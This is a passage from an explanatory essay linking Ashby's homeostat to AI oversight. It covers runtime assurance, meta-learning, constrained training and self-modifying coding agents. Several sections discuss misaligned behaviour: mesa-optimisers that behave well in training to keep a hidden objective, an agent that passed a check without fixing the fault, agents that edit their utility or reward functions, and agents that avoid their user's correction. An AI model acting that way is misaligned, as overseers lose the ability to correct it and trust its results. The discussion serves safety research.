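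Much of the recent work concerns the choice of backup. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a car can, so its backup controller has to bring it into a smaller region where it can safely remain. The safe set contains the states from which the backup can reach that region without breaking a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this approach to the VISTA F-16, a research jet. Far inside the safe set, the aircraft follows the commands of its human or AI operator. As the aircraft nears the boundary, the filter blends in more of the backup controller's commands, and at the boundary the backup takes over completely.

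Another method, called gatekeeper, calculates how long the main controller can continue before the backup would no longer work. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes it in a comparison of three such methods. For the car at a steady 20 m/s, 100 m from the obstacle and with the half-second delay, that time is (100 − 50)/20 = 2.5 seconds. Gatekeeper keeps the main controller in charge as long as the result is above zero and repeats the calculation as the car moves, so a slow loop of this kind has to check often even though it rarely acts.

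Spacecraft have an unusually good fallback in "safe mode", in which a satellite points its solar panels at the Sun and contacts the ground. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes this kind of recovery from switching to a simpler controller that can still finish the mission. It also notes that filters can enforce many constraints at once, while switching generally handles one or a few. This difference matters when a system has more than one essential variable, because a backup that protects one may endanger another.

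Researchers are also widening what counts as failure. Earlier monitors for autonomous driving focused on whether the car would avoid collisions and stay on the road, and whether a manoeuvre was possible. But a command that avoids a collision can still make the car's task impossible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates whether a command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

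*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes this arrangement as a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, and the monitor determines whether it may carry them out. The fallback can be less capable than the learned controller, but engineers must verify it. However capable the learned controller becomes, the guarantee still depends on a conventional controller for a physical system that engineers can describe with equations.

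### What general-purpose AI lacks

The method needs a model of what could happen next, a fallback known to be safe, and a measure of how close the danger is. All three are available for a car, at least on a dry road, but only partly available for an AI system that writes software, searches the web and corresponds with people.

AI oversight lacks an adequate model of what an AI system's actions will lead to. The laws of motion limit where a car can be in two seconds. Nobody has comparable equations for what happens when an AI system publishes a program or sends a message, because the result depends on what other people and programs do with it. A conservative model would have to allow for so many outcomes that a controller using it might block almost every action.

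In a sealed test environment, operators can stop a self-modifying AI and restore an earlier copy with little loss. Outside such an environment, stopping the system does not recall messages it has sent or retrieve copied data, and it may do harm if the system is halfway through changing a hospital's records. An earlier version may also be a poor fallback, because it may have worked under earlier conditions without ever being verified.

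Danger can be measured for only a few quantities, such as spending. If an AI system may spend £1,000, can commit at most £50 a second, and takes two seconds to cut off, the overseer must act while at least £100 remains. This is the braking calculation again, and it works because the rate of spending has a known maximum. It does not work for the sudden lethal changes that Ashby's homeostat could not avoid, unless the model already identifies the states from which they can occur.

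For most harms that worry AI overseers, such as deception or help with building a weapon, nobody has a quantity that can serve as h. A test score may fall as a system becomes more dangerous, but it does not show how many more changes the system could make before the harm became unavoidable. An overseer can therefore set a limit on the score but cannot calculate whether that limit leaves enough room to stop.

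## Meta-learning: an outer loop that trains a learner

Meta-learning, a branch of machine learning, produces systems that keep learning, unlike an aircraft's backup controller, which engineers finish before anyone relies on it. An inner loop learns a task, and an outer loop adjusts how the inner loop learns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the inner loop as working over the examples of one task and the outer loop over a set of tasks.

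Meta-learning is probably the closest technical relative of Ashby's two loops, but it has a separate history. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced one of its best-known methods, MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Their references go back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis but do not include Ashby. The comparison is therefore an analogy, although a few machine-learning researchers have drawn it. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a paper on networks that store memories, credits Ashby with the insight that a system in a changing world needs a second, slower loop, and calls the homeostat a "two-clock machine".

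### MAML: a starting point that learns quickly

MAML looks for starting weights from which a neural network can learn a new task in a few steps. Let θ be the starting weights and Lᵢ the loss, or error, on task i. The gradient ∇Lᵢ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the other way reduces it. The inner loop takes such a step on each task:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

The outer loop then changes the starting weights to reduce the total loss after those steps:

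θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′).

Here α and β are the step sizes. Because the outer loop measures the loss after learning, a starting point can perform poorly on every task and still score well, as long as one step from it leads to a low loss.

Finn and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying height and timing. After one training step on five points from a new wave, MAML's average squared error was 0.67, against 2.41 for a network given ordinary training on all the waves. Ten steps reduced the errors to 0.35 and 2.19. The ordinary network had learned something close to the average of many contradictory waves, which was a poor starting point for learning any one of them.

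### DiscoRL: a learning rule found by machine

MAML learns a model's initial parameters, but its designers wrote the learning rule, gradient descent, by hand. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), DeepMind researchers trained the learning rule as well, using toy environments, and found that it also worked to some extent on Atari video games. Its much stronger successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

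DiscoRL trains agents that learn from rewards. Each agent's network outputs probabilities for its possible actions, along with extra predictions that have no preset meaning. A separate meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and produces targets for those outputs.

- Inner loop: each agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
- Outer loop: many agents play different games with the same meta-network, and the program changes the meta-network in the direction that would have earned them more reward.

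The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents learn nothing useful from its first targets. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that a rule discovered on 57 Atari games also trained agents successfully in two unfamiliar collections of environments. The researchers then added those collections to the training set and discovered a second rule, Disco103, which they tested on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and they improved with more, and more varied, training environments.

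Discovery takes a lot of computation. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, and that the earlier Atari rule needed about 34 billion steps of play. Gaspard also tried Disco103 on much smaller agents, which learned for 4 million steps from short lists of numbers instead of images. It beat DQN, a standard hand-written algorithm from 2015, on two of six human-designed tasks and lost on the other four. These agents were very different from those used for discovery, so this doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, but it suggests that the rule's advantage depends on the kind of agent it trains.

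Gaspard's main experiment replaced the human-designed training games with sixteen randomly generated ones. The resulting rule trained agents better than an untrained rule did on all 26 games tested, but it did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. It had received far less training than DiscoRL.

### SEAL: a language model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that uses an outer loop to teach a language model how to update its own weights. The model received a passage and listed its implications, and this list was called a self-edit. The inner loop trained the model on the self-edit, and the updated model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, a self-edit earned a reward of 1 if it improved the answers and 0 if it didn't, though in the passage experiments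 only the best of several self-edits received the reward. The original model then trained on the successful self-edits so that it would write more like them.

The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly after learning from one passage, and after learning from 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
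| Passage and implications, before outer-loop training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications, after outer-loop training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of the outer loop, a small model wrote slightly better training material than the larger GPT-4.1. But a good part of the improvement came before the outer loop. For one passage, writing implications added 6.2 percentage points and the outer loop added another 7.3. For 200 passages, the outer loop added only 2.8 points.

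In a second experiment, the model chose how to transform the examples in a set of visual puzzles and how to train on them. It made five attempts at each of eight puzzles and succeeded in 29 of the 40 (72.5 per cent), compared with 20 per cent without outer-loop training and 0 per cent without any weight update. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the best human-designed settings could solve.

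SEAL shares a weakness with the homeostat, which lost an old adaptation whenever it made a new one. As the model edited itself for one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. The reward depended only on its answers about the current passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising this decline, which in Ashby's terms would mean adding a variable for the outer loop to monitor.

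Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let a model choose some of the training settings and write the instructions for producing self-edits, which people had written in SEAL. The best version scored 45.1 per cent on the passage questions, compared with 50.3 per cent for the best human-written instruction. The model's instructions also quickly became similar to one another. Showing it a record of its best and worst earlier attempts helped for a while, but could also speed up the loss of variety. The homeostat never lost variety in this way, because past success had no influence on its random settings.

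Other successors do not change the model's weights. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the outer loop trains a "reflector" that draws lessons from an agent's attempts, and these lessons help with types of task not included in training. *Meta-TTL* (2026) revises the written instructions an agent follows to improve between attempts. It compares each revision with the current version on a set of validation tasks to decide which to keep. Agents that edit their own code extend this approach.

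### How the outer loop differs from Ashby's slow loop

Ashby's slow loop acts only when an essential variable goes outside its limits. The outer loops of MAML and DiscoRL make a change after every batch of tasks, however well the learner is doing, until the researchers end the training. The outer loops usually stop then. Disco103's weights stay fixed while new agents learn from it, so the outer loop will not respond if one of those agents begins to behave dangerously. In this respect, the outer loop resembles the evolutionary algorithm that prepared Di Paolo's robot more than the changing connections that let the robot recover from swapped sensors.

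The two levels of meta-learning also don't exactly match Ashby's. His fast loop only produces behaviour, and his slow loop learns. In meta-learning the inner loop already learns, so the outer loop is a third level above Ashby's two.

Most outer loops also use better guidance than chance, such as a gradient, so they avoid the impossibly long searches that blind trial would need in a large network. SEAL is closer to the homeostat because it tries candidates and keeps those that pass, but its later candidates come from a model trained on its earlier successes.

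Which parts of a system can still change once it is in use also matters for oversight. *AutoHebb* (2026) describes a network that alters some of its own connections as it learns. The outer loop sets the weights that control those alterations, and the inner loop cannot change them. In SEAL, by contrast, the same model writes the self-edits and is changed by them, so each update may affect how it writes the next one. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits instead.

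### Averages against limits

MAML's outer loop reduces the total loss over all tasks, so better results on some tasks can offset a bad result on another. Ashby's slow loop does not allow this, because it triggers a change whenever any essential variable is outside its limits.

A learner with a single adjustable number x shows the difference. Suppose it faces three tasks, each with loss (x − c)²/2, where c is 1, 3 or 10. One inner step of size 0.5 takes x to

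x − 0.5(x − c) = (x + c)/2,

which is halfway to c and leaves a loss of (x − c)²/8. Suppose also that a loss above 3 on any task is unsafe.

| Starting point | Loss, c = 1 | Loss, c = 3 | Loss, c = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.67 | 1.68 | 0.35 | 3.56 | 1.86 |
| 5.10 | 2.10 | 0.55 | 3.00 | 1.88 |
| 5.50 | 2.53 | 0.78 | 2.53 | 1.95 |

Starting at the mean of the three values of c, 4.67, gives the lowest average loss but leaves the third task over the limit. Any start between about 5.10 and 5.90 keeps all three tasks within the limit. Moving the start from 4.67 to 5.50 raises the average loss by less than 5 per cent, but an outer loop that minimises only the average loss will not make that move.

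Real systems show the same problem. On Space Invaders, Gaspard's discovered rule produced an average score of 178, compared with 150 for the untrained rule. Three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, but the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule's average.

In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020), Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai found a wider gap when they trained MAML to recognise handwritten characters from 25 alphabets. Large alphabets supplied most of the training problems. In the hardest version, with twenty characters to tell apart and one example of each, MAML's average accuracy was 99.2 per cent when each alphabet was weighted by its share of the training problems, but its accuracy on the worst alphabet was 33.9 per cent.

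Collins and colleagues changed the outer loop to minimise the loss on whichever task was currently worst. In the example above, this rule chooses 5.50. In the experiment, it raised accuracy on the worst training alphabet from 33.9 to 82.4 per cent, while the weighted average fell from 99.2 to 92.2. On alphabets that the network had not trained on, the worst result improved only from 49.7 to 58.4 per cent. Their theory for new tasks covers mixtures of the training tasks, and a new alphabet may not be such a mixture.

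### Constrained training

Minimising the worst loss goes on sacrificing the average even when every task is already safe. Constrained training puts the limit into the problem directly. It minimises the loss subject to the condition that some cost C stays at or below a limit d, usually by adding a penalty λ(C − d) to the loss. The multiplier λ changes after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η sets how fast it moves. The penalty grows while the cost is over the limit and shrinks, eventually to zero, while the cost is under it. This brings back part of Ashby's slow loop, because crossing a limit now changes a setting that governs how the system learns.

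In the three-task example, let C be the third task's loss, with d = 3 and η = 0.1, and suppose the learner finds the best starting point for each new value of λ.

| Round | Multiplier λ | Starting point | Third task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.67 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 4.95 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 5.04 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 5.07 | 3.03 |

The start approaches 5.10, the point within the limit that has the lowest average. But the third task exceeds its limit in all four rounds, because the penalty grows only when a limit is violated. The method is therefore safest where violations do no harm. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies it to robot controllers trained inside a learned simulation.

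Many constrained methods limit the expected cost, which is another average. If the overseer in the example had capped the average loss at 3, the first starting point would have met the cap with an average of 1.86, λ would have stayed at zero, and the loss on the third task would have stayed at 3.56. Likewise, a language model could meet a cap on average harmfulness while giving a few terrible answers among many harmless ones. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) is stricter and requires the agent to stay within its limits in every state it visits.

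The cost also needs a sensor to measure it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests constrained training on a small language model and uses a second model to score how harmful the first model's answers are. Keeping that score below a threshold limits harm only to the extent that the second model recognises it.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a multiplier to steer a language model's answers without changing the model's weights. In tests, the method improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The multiplier is the solution to the expected-cost problem when the method chooses among complete answers, but the same calculation is only a heuristic when it steers an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

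*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a stronger result for a system that is still learning. In simulation, where constraint violations are allowed, the algorithm collects good policies for many tasks and one cautious policy that is safe for all of them. On a new task, it starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in a more rewarding one as evidence accumulates. With high probability, every mixture it uses is safe. In a small grid world, the algorithm learned faster than the comparison methods and kept to the constraint.

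The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that a single policy is safe for every possible task with some margin. In the hardest cases, halving that margin requires at least about four times as many trials.

"Safe" here again refers to an expected value. The algorithm mixes two policies by choosing one at random at the start of an episode and following it to the end. Suppose the cautious policy is 0.4 inside the limit on average and the rewarding one is 0.6 outside it. If the rewarding policy runs in a share α of episodes, the mixture's margin is

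0.4(1 − α) − 0.6α = 0.4 − α.

The mixture therefore counts as safe for α up to 0.4, at which two episodes in five follow a policy that breaks the limit on average. This may be acceptable for wear on a machine, where small excesses can cancel out over time, but not where a single excess could kill someone.

### A learner with aims of its own

Even limits on every task would leave a problem that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search through possible networks, and they called the search algorithm the base optimiser. The network it finds may itself search for actions that achieve some objective, in which case they called it a mesa-optimiser. The base optimiser selects networks by their results without directly checking their objectives, so a network with a different objective can survive if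 it gets good results in training.

Suppose the exit is green in every training maze. A learner that looks for exits and a learner that looks for green things will get identical scores, so an outer loop that selects by score cannot distinguish them. Their behavior differs only in a maze with a blue exit and a green wall. Constrained training would not help, because both learners stay within any limit on their training results. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a learner that understood it was in training and behaved well so that training would not change its objective.

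Meta-learning makes part of this argument easy to accept, because its outer loops produce learners on purpose. Those learners also contain some things that nobody planned. In DiscoRL, for example, the extra predictions had no meaning at first, but Oh and colleagues found that they came to anticipate large rewards and how varied the agent's future choices would be. These predictions were useful, but they were not aims, and the agents were still learning from the games' rewards.

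Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train an agent alongside a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. When they paired the trained agent with the original, untrained partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The agent had become slightly worse, but the partner's learning had hidden this, so an outer loop that selected by team score would have rewarded the agent.

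The same experiments also give reason not to blame machine-discovered rules in particular. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard hand-written method, in team score and in improvement with unfamiliar partners. Hand-written rules can also produce good scores for the wrong reasons. In a cooking game, agents trained by MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

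Cheong and colleagues' model had unusual control over its own training, and it settled into repetitive instructions that beat a weaker human-written instruction but not the best one. That looks more like a search that stopped finding new options than the pursuit of a hidden objective. Discovered rules and trained reflectors also succeeded on new tasks, but this is weaker evidence against the argument, because a capable learner with the wrong aim might do well on them too. All these experiments measured performance, so they support the claim that selecting a learner by its results doesn't determine how it works internally, but they don't show that any of these learners had aims of its own.

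The design of the sensor matters whether or not such aims appear. SEAL's reward depends on questions supplied with each passage, which the model could not change. This limits SEAL to passages that already have questions, so Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. A model that did so could raise its reward by learning more from the passage or by writing easier questions, and the outer loop would reinforce both.

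## Agents that rewrite their own code

SEAL's model could change its own weights but not the questions used to score it. Some newer systems have more freedom because they can edit their own code. These systems are agents, programs that let a language model use tools and work through a task in many steps. When an agent edits its own code, it does much of what an outer loop does in meta-learning. In 1962 Ashby argued that no machine can take over all of that work, because a change in a machine's organisation must come from something else coupled to it.

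### Ashby's argument against self-organisation

Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes a machine from its present state to its next one. A self-organising machine would have to change that rule. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook page about his work, summarises why he thought this impossible. If the rule seems to vary with the machine's state, the real rule is a longer one that covers every state and never varies. If an input changes the rule, the change comes from outside the machine. Counting the source of that input as part of the machine only produces a larger machine with an unchanging rule.

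The homeostat fits this description. Its switches change how the magnets behave, but nothing changes the rule that the switches follow.

Ashby accepted calling a system self-organising when its separate parts join up, but he denied that a machine could change itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense", he wrote (quoted in Berrisford, 2017, *More on self-organisation varieties*). A machine S can only appear to change itself in this way when it is coupled to another machine, and S is then self-organising within the larger whole.

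The objection on the notebook page is that most people mean something else by self-organisation, and Ashby's argument does depend heavily on his definition. The argument also proves little about software. A program that overwrites every line of its own code still runs on a processor with a fixed set of instructions, so Ashby's condition holds. But the processor will run a harmful program as readily as a harmless one, so oversight requires a fixed part that limits harm.

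Ashby's aphorism "The fault cannot be in the part responsible for the repair" is more useful as a condition on reliable repair than as a literal claim, since repair equipment can break too. An agent whose file editor is broken cannot use that editor to fix it. A test that always reports success is a worse fault, because nothing appears to be wrong and the agent has no reason to repair anything.

### The Gödel machine: proof before change

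In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber designed a program that could rewrite all of its own software. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The initial program has one part that deals with the environment and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u. Typically u is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher tries out candidate rewrites and proofs until it has proved that

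u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching).

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that switching now is better than waiting. The value of waiting includes any better rewrite that its proof searcher might find later. The proof must also account for the further rewrites that the switch would lead to. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine needs no separate levels for learning, learning to learn and so on.

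One of his examples is a machine that will run for 100 years and could spend ten of them building faster hardware. If it earns reward at a rate r now, nothing while building, and r′ afterwards, it has to prove that 90r′ > 100r, so the new hardware must raise its rate of reward by more than 11 per cent.

The homeostat had to try each wrong setting before it could reject it, whereas a Gödel machine would reject bad rewrites without running them, which would make it much safer if the proofs were available. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine would have to reject some good rewrites because it could not prove them useful. Schmidhuber did not see this as a concern, because humans could not prove those rewrites useful either.

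In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody can write axioms from which such effects follow. Even a valid proof would apply only where the axioms match the real world.

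All the software in Schmidhuber's design can be modified. A rewrite cannot change a few parts reserved by the hardware, such as the clock, but it can replace the utility function if the new function is provably better according to the old one. The machine may even delete its proof searcher, for example if the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever forever, since time spent on proofs would then be wasted.

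### The Darwin Gödel Machine: test after change

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They kept the language model's weights fixed and let the agent edit only the Python code around the model, which contains its instructions, tools and ways of working. They began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files, and put it in an archive. Each of 80 rounds on the benchmark SWE-bench then had four steps:

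1. **Selection.** The system draws a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many working offspring lowers it, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Self-edit.** The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
3. **Test.** The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
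4. **Archiving.** The system keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit a codebase, and otherwise discards it.

The selection rule gives weaker agents a real chance. In a simplified version that divides each score by one plus the number of offspring, an agent that scores 50 per cent and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while an agent that scores 30 per cent and has none gets 0.30.

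In Ashby's terms, the ability to keep editing code is the only essential variable with a hard limit. The benchmark score affects an agent's chance of becoming a parent, but a low score never removes a working agent from the archive. The limit therefore protects the process of self-modification, but it would not exclude a dangerous agent that still edited code well.

The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The search used only 50 of the Polyglot tasks, and on those the score rose more, from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. Some of the extra gain is probably luck. An agent that solves 31 per cent of all the tasks will typically score within about 6.5 points of that on a random 50, and choosing the highest of many such scores favours agents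 that scored high by chance.

Most of the improvement seems to be real, because it carried over to another language model and another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5 per cent. The useful edits were fairly ordinary. One let the agent view part of a file instead of the whole, and another had it make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

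Two comparison runs show which parts of the method were responsible for the improvement. In one, the first agent did all the editing, and progress slowed after early gains. In the other, the system had no archive and always edited the latest working version, so one poor edit made later improvements harder. In the full run on SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents and would have been discarded under a rule that kept only improvements. The archive also gives overseers a record of every edit and earlier versions to return to, neither of which the homeostat had.

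Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. In a side experiment, however, an agent satisfied a check without fixing the fault it was meant to detect. They warn that repeated self-modification could amplify any gap between a benchmark and what people want. Among other options, they suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to the design that follows from Ashby's argument.

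### Successors that edit the editing procedure

The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes several related systems. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program while it runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents using a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, so it can choose an agent that has a modest score itself but whose descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a software problem, and the changes can take effect during that same task.

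The Darwin Gödel Machine still depended on a fixed, human-written procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself.

They tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, on tasks the agents had not seen during the search.

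| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and an agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5. Hyperagents did not beat the hand-adapted version by a statistically significant margin, but they matched it without people having to rewrite the editing procedure for each new subject.

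A further test gives better evidence that the meta agents had improved. Zhang and colleagues used the meta agents from the first two subjects, without further changes, to develop agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best new agents scored 0.630 after 50 rounds. Transferring only the meta agent gave a score of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent. But with 200 rounds and an editable meta agent, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610, against 0.640 for those with transferred agents. That difference was not significant, so the transfer may speed up early progress without leading to better agents in the end.

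For stability and safety, Zhang and colleagues did not let agents in their main hyperagent experiments change how the system scored them or chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes both hyperagents and Gödel Agent as "fully open-ended", which goes too far for those experiments. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the system improve its own method of choosing parents, and they regard further steps in that direction as promising.

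The hyperagent researchers see a fixed meta agent as a bottleneck, and point out that adding another level to improve it would only move the bottleneck up a level. Ashby would have agreed about the regress, but he would have concluded that something has to stay fixed. Designers can choose what to keep fixed, and the hyperagent experiments kept the evaluation fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that keeping the improvement from degenerating becomes a challenge as these methods become more open-ended.

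### When an agent would change its own goals

An agent with access to all of its code could also edit the part that defines its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an ideal agent would do so. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent maximises the sum of its utilities, discounted by a factor γ at each step.

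In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9, that honest play yields a utility of 0.6 per move, and that after the change the agent would play carelessly and get only 0.1 per move by the original utility function. A constant utility of c per move then adds up to a discounted total of c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c.

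| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its future goal ("hedonistic") | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| By its present goal, expecting to play as before ("ignorant") | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| By its present goal, expecting careless play ("realistic") | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its present utility function. An agent that doesn't foresee these effects has no reason to seek or avoid damage to itself, so it may damage itself by accident. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion about goal preservation. The Gödel machine's rule for changing its utility function follows the same principle.

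"Harmless" here means harmless by the standard of the first utility function. If the designers got that function wrong and tried to correct it, the realistic agent would resist. It might also edit itself so that it stopped learning new values or exploring. The theorem doesn't cover the agent making the chess program report wins that never happened, because that changes the information reaching the utility function, not the function itself.

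In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each state of the world and the agent learns to maximise the score. The function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out, it is a modifiable part of the world in which the agent acts. An agent can tamper with the reward function or with its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats both problems. In Ashby's scheme, they correspond roughly to changing the limits and changing the sensor.

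They illustrate the first kind of tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

R = w₁ × (diamonds in the area) + w₂ × (rocks in the area).

The user wants diamonds, so the correct weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, but the initial weights reward rocks. The weights are corrected if the agent passes the user, but the agent can also change them itself by standing on certain squares. With one diamond and two rocks within reach, the maximum reward per step is 1 under the corrected function, 2 under the initial one, and 3 if both weights are set to +1.

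- An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both weights to +1 and collects everything.
- An agent that judges the future by its present function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges by its present function but plans as if it will never change neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It receives the correction on its way and collects diamonds.
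- An agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user intended goes to the user as soon as it can, and then collects diamonds.

Foresight therefore made the agent safer in the 2016 paper, where it stopped the agent from damaging itself, but less safe in the 2019 paper, where it led the agent to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An overseer who may have set the wrong limits would find it hard to give up the ability to change them.

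The agent that treats feedback as evidence seems to escape this choice, but it needs a correct description of how feedback relates to the user's intentions. If its designers get that description wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The results also rest on assumptions that may fail. One is that other people don't react to the agent's reward function. If they do, the agent might change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

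### Testing the theory against working systems

The Gödel machine fits the theory because it was designed as an ideal maximiser with the right rule for judging changes. It would presumably also resist correction, since before accepting a corrected utility function it would have to prove that the new function was better by the standard of the old one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the theory less well. A language model reads some logs and suggests a feature without calculating the long-term value of the edit, so the theory cannot predict what it will suggest. The selection process fits better because it favours whatever scores highest. It scores each new agent by the original standard as long as the scoring code is fixed. If agents could edit that code, the process would score each agent by that agent's own version of the standard, as the hedonistic agent does.

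An agent could do this without planning to. Suppose that one edit in a hundred accidentally made the scoring code report a perfect result. Over 80 edits, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 per cent. The affected agent would be twice as likely to become a parent as an agent that scored 50 per cent and had the same number of offspring, and its own offspring would inherit the fault. In these systems, the protection that a realistic agent gets from its own foresight has to come from outside the agent.

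A fixed standard protects people only if it measures what they care about. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies when an agent can reliably adopt modifications it generated itself. The theory's guarantees about reward apply to "ideal utility" only under an additional condition. Its main setting also assumes that the agent's modifications do not affect which tasks users bring to it. That is a strong assumption for a widely used agent, because people tend to give a system harder tasks as it becomes more capable.

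Self-modification can also weaken correction while leaving both the goal and the evaluation alone. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) asks when apparently rational edits destroy the conditions for learning. The trouble comes from capacity, roughly the range of different rules a learner can represent. A standard result in learning theory says that a learner choosing among N possible rules, one of which is exactly right, needs at most about

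(ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples to get its error below ε with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 100 examples are enough for 2¹⁰ rules, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules need about 7,000. An agent that kept enlarging its capacity to improve its score could therefore outgrow any fixed number of corrections.

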